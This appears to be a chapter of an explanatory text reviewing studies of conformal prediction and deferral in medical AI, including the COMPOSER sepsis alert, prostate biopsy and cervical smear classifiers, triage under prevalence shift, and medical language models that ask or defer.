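Before giving a score, COMPOSER checks whether the patient resembles those it learned from (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). It reduces the patient's data to a short list of numbers and compares them with two sets of earlier cases, one with sepsis and one without. For each set it computes a p-value, the share of earlier cases that look at least as unusual as the new one. If 8 of 200 earlier cases do, the p-value is 4%. If both p-values are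 5% or lower, COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.

COMPOSER was developed and tested on the records of 515,720 patients from two American hospital systems. It withheld a score for about 20% of hours in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with sepsis. In a typical group of patients, it withheld scores for every relevant hour in only about 1% of those with sepsis.

These rates show that the 5% isn't a conformal guarantee. If the earlier cases were a random sample, a new patient without sepsis would fail the test against the non-septic set only about 5% of the time, so COMPOSER could withhold its prediction for at most about 5% of those hours. It withheld 14% to 28%, depending on the hospital and department. The researchers chose the comparison cases to make the whole system perform best, based on how much data was missing and how wrong the model had been, rather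 than drawing them at random. The resulting filter may be good, but its threshold is tuned. Even a valid guarantee would limit how often the program mistakes a familiar patient for an unfamiliar one, not how often it misses sepsis.

COMPOSER also doesn't defer to a human when it withholds a score, because an indeterminate hour produces no alert asking anyone to look at the patient. The danger is reduced because COMPOSER never treats anyone and staff watch every patient anyway. But Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score.

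The aim was to reduce false alarms. In the second hospital system's intensive-care units, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, about 85% fewer than the 0.296 from a simpler neural network. But the share of alarms that were correct was only slightly higher, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. If COMPOSER had kept all the simpler network's correct alarms, that share would have been about 67%. Either it lost most of those correct alarms, or the two published measures count alarms differently. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the conformal check, because COMPOSER, unlike the simpler network, gives less weight to old measurements.

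### Deaths before and after the alerts

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, followed 6,217 patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. The COMPOSER model went live in early December 2022; 5,065 of the patients arrived between January 2021 and that date, and 1,152 arrived in the five months after. The study tests the whole system, including the nurses who received the model's alerts.

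After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, using a statistical model of earlier trends, the season and how ill the patients were. The estimated reduction is 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths.

More than half of that reduction comes from the prediction. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Predicting a rate above 10.3% is reasonable because the alerts ran mostly in winter and early spring, and sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter. But the model was based on data from only two earlier winters, both during the Covid pandemic.

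The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, which serves many poorer patients. Staff completed the recommended set of early sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a predicted 48.4%, and the completion rate improved at both hospitals.

The study can't show how much the conformal check contributed. The hospitals introduced the neural network, the check, the alert and the staff training together. No group of patients had the same alerts without the check, and no group went without alerts over the same months. Other sepsis alerts may work too. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients, published in 2017, in which a different algorithm reduced deaths. According to Shashikumar and colleagues, no sepsis algorithm before COMPOSER had a built-in check for unfamiliar patients. To measure the value of the check, a hospital could randomly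 assign patients to COMPOSER with or without it and count both deaths and false alarms.

The study also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Some of them may have received unnecessary antibiotics because of an alert.

*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) later used COMPOSER's scores to sort 34,087 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. At a hospital in Irvine that had played no part in developing the model, doctors' records confirmed sepsis in 46% of the patients with high scores and 14% of those with low scores, so the score carries over to a new hospital reasonably well. The study examined when to give antibiotics and did not test the conformal check or the effect of the alerts on deaths.

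### How the nurses responded

When a patient's score passed the threshold, an alert appeared the next time a nurse opened the patient's chart. It listed the main reasons for the score and offered three responses: no infection suspected, treatment or tests already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". Nurses chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts. They closed only 5.9% without responding, and the pattern of responses stayed steady over the five months.

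The nurses were much more attentive to alerts than the testers of Claude Code were to permission requests, but they also received far fewer. The two departments together had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. A nurse who sees an alert every two or three weeks has little chance to develop a habit of dismissing them. The hospitals had also prepared for months. Doctors reviewed the alerts in a silent trial before any nurse saw one, and the developers adjusted the system in response.

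Patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse closed the alert without responding. Boussina and colleagues consider it plausible that the alerts saved lives this way. However, the difference was almost as large, 19 hours, when the nurse reported that treatment or tests were already in progress, and the alert can hardly have caused the difference in those cases. Nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill, and those patients would have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

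The number of alerts raises another doubt. In earlier tests at the threshold the hospitals used, about 20% of alerts were correct. At that rate, about 225 of the roughly 1,120 alerts over the five months would have been for patients with sepsis. If those patients had an average risk of death, about 26 would have died without COMPOSER, and the alerts would have had to save 22 of them. Perhaps the alerts were more accurate in live use, or were for patients at much higher risk. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis, which would have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

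### One error in 794 biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested the coverage guarantee in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Their AI system judged whether prostate biopsies, which are thin samples of tissue, contained cancer. Each biopsy's prediction set could contain "benign", "cancer" or both. If the set contained both, the system flagged the biopsy for a pathologist.

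The AI system alone made 14 errors on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as its training data. With conformal prediction and an error budget of 0.1%, it flagged 175 (22%) and made one error on the other 619.

However, the calibration set was too small to support an error limit of 0.1%. The researchers set a separate threshold for each answer, using 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. The lowest limits these samples can support, given by 1/(n + 1), are 0.21% for benign tissue and 0.27% for cancer. Under the standard formula, every set would have contained both answers and the pathologist would have seen every biopsy. The researchers' version probably leaves out the "+ 1", in which case the limit it guarantees is 0.2% to 0.3%. One error in 794 is consistent with either limit. The calibration biopsies also came from only 123 men, and several samples from one man provide less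 information than the same number from different men.

The results were worse on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, such as harmless growths that look like cancer. The system flagged 143 of them, or 80%. It decided the other 36 alone and got 3 wrong, an error rate of 8.3%. Only two of those 36 were benign, and it called both cancer. Flagging still helped a great deal, since the AI system made 44 errors without it, but a pathologist who relied on the 0.1% error rate would have expected far fewer mistakes.

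Grading a cancer's aggressiveness was much harder than detecting the cancer, partly because expert pathologists often disagree about the grade. With an allowed error rate of 20%, the system gave a single correct grade for only 37% of the 354 cancers.

The error rate exceeded the budget when the biopsies came from a different scanner or laboratory, as the theory allows. A statistical test comparing the new cases with the calibration set could detect the change with 49 biopsies when only the scanner was new, and with 10 to 12 when the laboratory was new too. These numbers are for a single check of one batch, so a laboratory that wants to test after every biopsy needs an anytime-valid alarm instead.

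The usual remedy is to recalibrate on local cases, where the quality of the checks matters as much as their number. Suppose a hospital wants software to clear some head scans without urgent review, and uses its routine reports to determine the correct answers. If the original reader missed a disease and the software clears that scan, the clearance will count as correct.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

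*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) used images of cervical smears from a hospital in rural Kenya. Four experts sorted each of 438 small test images into one of four classes: normal, mildly abnormal, seriously abnormal or unusable. Their agreement was only fair by the usual standard.

The study compared three conformal methods on three neural networks. With the allowed error rate set at 5%, the prediction sets contained the majority's answer for 89% to 98% of the images, depending on the method and network. Four of the nine combinations fell short of the 95% target. One possible reason is that seriously abnormal images made up 8.9% of the test images but only 3.6% of the calibration images. The test images also came from just 25 smears, so chance could have played a large part.

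Hagos and colleagues then checked whether the sets matched the full range of the experts' answers. If two experts chose "normal" and two chose "mildly abnormal", an ideal set would contain exactly those two answers. Only about a third of the sets matched exactly. Coverage doesn't require an exact match, because a set with extra answers still counts as correct. But a doctor who reads a set as a list of the plausible diagnoses will often consider one that no expert chose, or overlook one that an expert did choose.

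The calibration set also leaves out many of the hardest cases. The researchers dropped 1,206 of the original 7,119 images because no two experts had given them the same label. Dropping them makes sense for training a classifier, but a clinic can't drop such patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The prediction sets didn't reliably flag unfamiliar images. When the researchers showed the three networks bone marrow instead of cervical tissue, the sets grew for only one of them. COMPOSER's separate check for unfamiliar patients is meant to catch such cases.

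The study doesn't report how many images a deferral rule would have sent to an expert. The number would probably have been large, because with a 5% budget the average set contained 1.6 to 2.5 of the four classes.

### Patients released without review

When a hospital adopts a model from another hospital where more patients have the disease, the model overestimates everyone's risk. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the natural repair, lowering all the risk estimates until they match the local rate, can make a conformal rule release many of the patients it should catch.

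Researchers studied 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. The models came from another group of patients with a higher death rate. If the prediction set contained only "survives", the system released the patient without review. Otherwise, a human reviewed the patient. The researchers repeatedly split the patients into three parts, one for correcting the risk estimates, one for calibration and one for testing.

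With a 10% error budget and a model based on clinical records, the system sent every patient to review when it used the original estimates. After the correction, only 42.5% needed review, and coverage stayed almost the same, at 91.0% compared with 91.7%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die, even though its review rate and coverage both looked excellent.

For example, suppose a hospital calibrates on 99 patients, of whom 20 die. The model divides them into a safer group of 70, of whom 8 die, and a riskier group of 29, of whom 12 die. As in the first invoice example, split conformal prediction with a 10% budget uses the 90th smallest score as its threshold.

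| | Original estimates | Corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death given to the safer 70 | 60% | 15% |
| Risk of death given to the other 29 | 80% | 32% |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probability an outcome needs to stay in the set | 20% | 32% |
| Patients sent to review | 99 | 29 |
| Sets that contain the true outcome | 99 of 99 | 91 of 99 |
| Deaths among released patients | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

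The corrected estimates are more accurate on average, but the rule can still meet its coverage target while missing many deaths, because most patients survive and the survivors largely determine the threshold. "Dies" is no longer in the prediction set for anyone in the safer group, including the 8 patients who die.

The coverage guarantee therefore protects sick patients less as the disease becomes rarer. If a share π of patients have the disease and the allowed error rate is α, coverage among those patients is at least 1 − α/π, or zero if that is negative. With a 10% allowed error rate, this minimum is 80% when half of patients are sick, 56% at the study's 22.8% death rate, and zero when one patient in ten is sick.

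A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released 41% of those who died, with or without the correction. A standard conformal method for label shift did even worse with that model, sending only 8% of patients to review and releasing 84.5% of those who died. This was presumably because deaths in the new group were not only rarer but also looked different.

Setting a separate threshold for each outcome limits missed deaths directly, just as calibrating only on harmful invoices would limit missed harmful invoices for the invoice company. For the clinical model, separate thresholds cut the share of deaths released without review from 39% to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review because there were too few deaths to calibrate on. A 10% limit on missed deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, and a set of 31 patients contained about seven on average.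 Li and colleagues calculate that a hospital with this death rate needs at least 55 calibration patients for a 90% chance of getting nine deaths.

All these results come from one small group of patients, and the share of deaths released varied widely between splits. The study also excluded patients whose outcome after two years was unknown. It therefore provides strong evidence that this failure can happen, but only a weak indication of how often.

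### When deferring leaves the missed patients behind

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found that selective prediction made models perform worse on the intensive-care cases they kept. It should improve performance on those cases, because the models hand over the doubtful ones. The models predicted whether patients had any of 25 conditions, such as kidney failure, from medical records, chest X-rays or both.

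The models were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The original version of the best model scored 0.739 across all patients. When it deferred its most uncertain cases, its average score on the rest, across different deferral rates, was 0.705. For the model that used only medical records, the score fell from 0.681 to 0.625.

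Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 900 patients a 5% risk, and 45 of them have the condition. It gives the other 100 a 55% risk, and 55 of them have it. Because 55% is close to 50%, where the model is least certain, the rule refers those 100 patients to a human and leaves the model to handle the 900 it is confident about.

| | All 1,000 patients | The 900 the model keeps |
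|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 91% | 95% |
| Patients with the condition whom the model identifies | 55 of 100 | 0 of 45 |
| Ranking score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The model hands over every patient it had correctly identified as ill and keeps every ill patient it had missed. Its accuracy rises to 95% because it predicts "healthy" for everyone left. A 5% conformal limit on wrong answers the model gives alone wouldn't prevent this, because the 45 missed patients are 4.5% of the total.

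Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to poor probability estimates for the rarer class. By their measure, the average error was 49 percentage points for patients who had a condition, but only about 2 points over all patients. The first figure covers only patients who turn out to be ill, however, and even a model with correct probabilities does badly on it. In the example above, both risks are exactly right, yet the error calculated this way would be more than 60 points. Even with correct probabilities, the failure can therefore occur whenever a condition is rare and the model can't identify many of the people who have it.

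The results also don't mean that patients would be worse off with the rule. In the example, a doctor now sees the 55 ill patients the model had found, and the model would have missed the other 45 without the rule too. The study uses old records and measures only the cases the model keeps. It doesn't test a conformal guarantee or the doctors' decisions. It shows that a hospital shouldn't treat the model's confidence as evidence that the remaining patients are healthy.

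Training the model with more emphasis on rare conditions raised the average score on the cases it kept from 0.705 to 0.764, but the gain varied a lot between conditions and was rarely statistically significant.

### Language models that can ask first

The same questions arise with medical language models, which work more like agents because they can collect information before they decide. Three studies from 2026 examine when such a model should commit to a decision. None provides a coverage guarantee, and none used its system to treat patients.

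*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends drugs and defers to a specialist when it is unsure. The study used clinic notes from two groups of children with epilepsy in Uganda, about 700 patients in all. The system learns from its mistakes by rewriting its own instructions. It then runs several versions of those instructions on each patient and uses the agreement between them as its measure of confidence. Without deferral, its first choice matched the doctor's prescription in 70% of visits in one group and 75% in the other. When it handled only the half of cases in which it was most confident, 95% matched, and in the most confident quarter 99% did.

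These are observed rates, and a guarantee would be looser, partly because several visits can come from the same child. A match also doesn't prove that the treatment was good, since the system would score well by copying a doctor's mistakes.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested three language models on 50 invented patients, presenting each patient with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the available evidence. In each of these 200 situations, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models did not all make the same choice in 137 situations. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%.

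Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it chose the extra fact itself, compared with 57% when the researchers chose the fact at random. Choosing the fact did not clearly make its diagnoses more accurate. They were right 65% of the time when Qwen chose and 67% of the time when the choice was random.

The researchers also compared this with a version in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. The published differences imply the following counts for the 200 situations.

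| | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses given | 137 | 108 |
| Correct | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong | 32 | 30 |
| Wrong as a share of all situations | 16% | 15% |
| Wrong as a share of diagnoses given | 23% | 28% |

The extra options made Qwen act alone less often, but most of the diagnoses it gave up were correct. Its selective risk, the error rate among cases where it acted alone, rose even though it made slightly fewer wrong diagnoses overall. The invented cases have known diagnoses but no agreed answer about when a model should ask or defer, so the study can't show which model made those choices best.

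In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) use "defer" to mean waiting for more evidence instead of handing over to a human. Their model decides after each stretch of conversation between a patient and medical staff whether to suggest a diagnosis yet. They trained it to commit early, to be right the first time and to stay right. Its first diagnosis was correct in 76.7% of 60 simulated emergency calls and 51.2% of 69 recorded history-taking examinations.

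Such a model could commit to a wrong diagnosis after any part of a conversation, so a hospital would have to calibrate on whole conversations, as a company would on an agent's whole runs. It would also have to count a conversation as a failure if the first diagnosis the model commits to is wrong. The hospital would need Learn then Test instead of basic conformal risk control, because a stricter threshold can make the model skip a correct early diagnosis and commit to a wrong one later.
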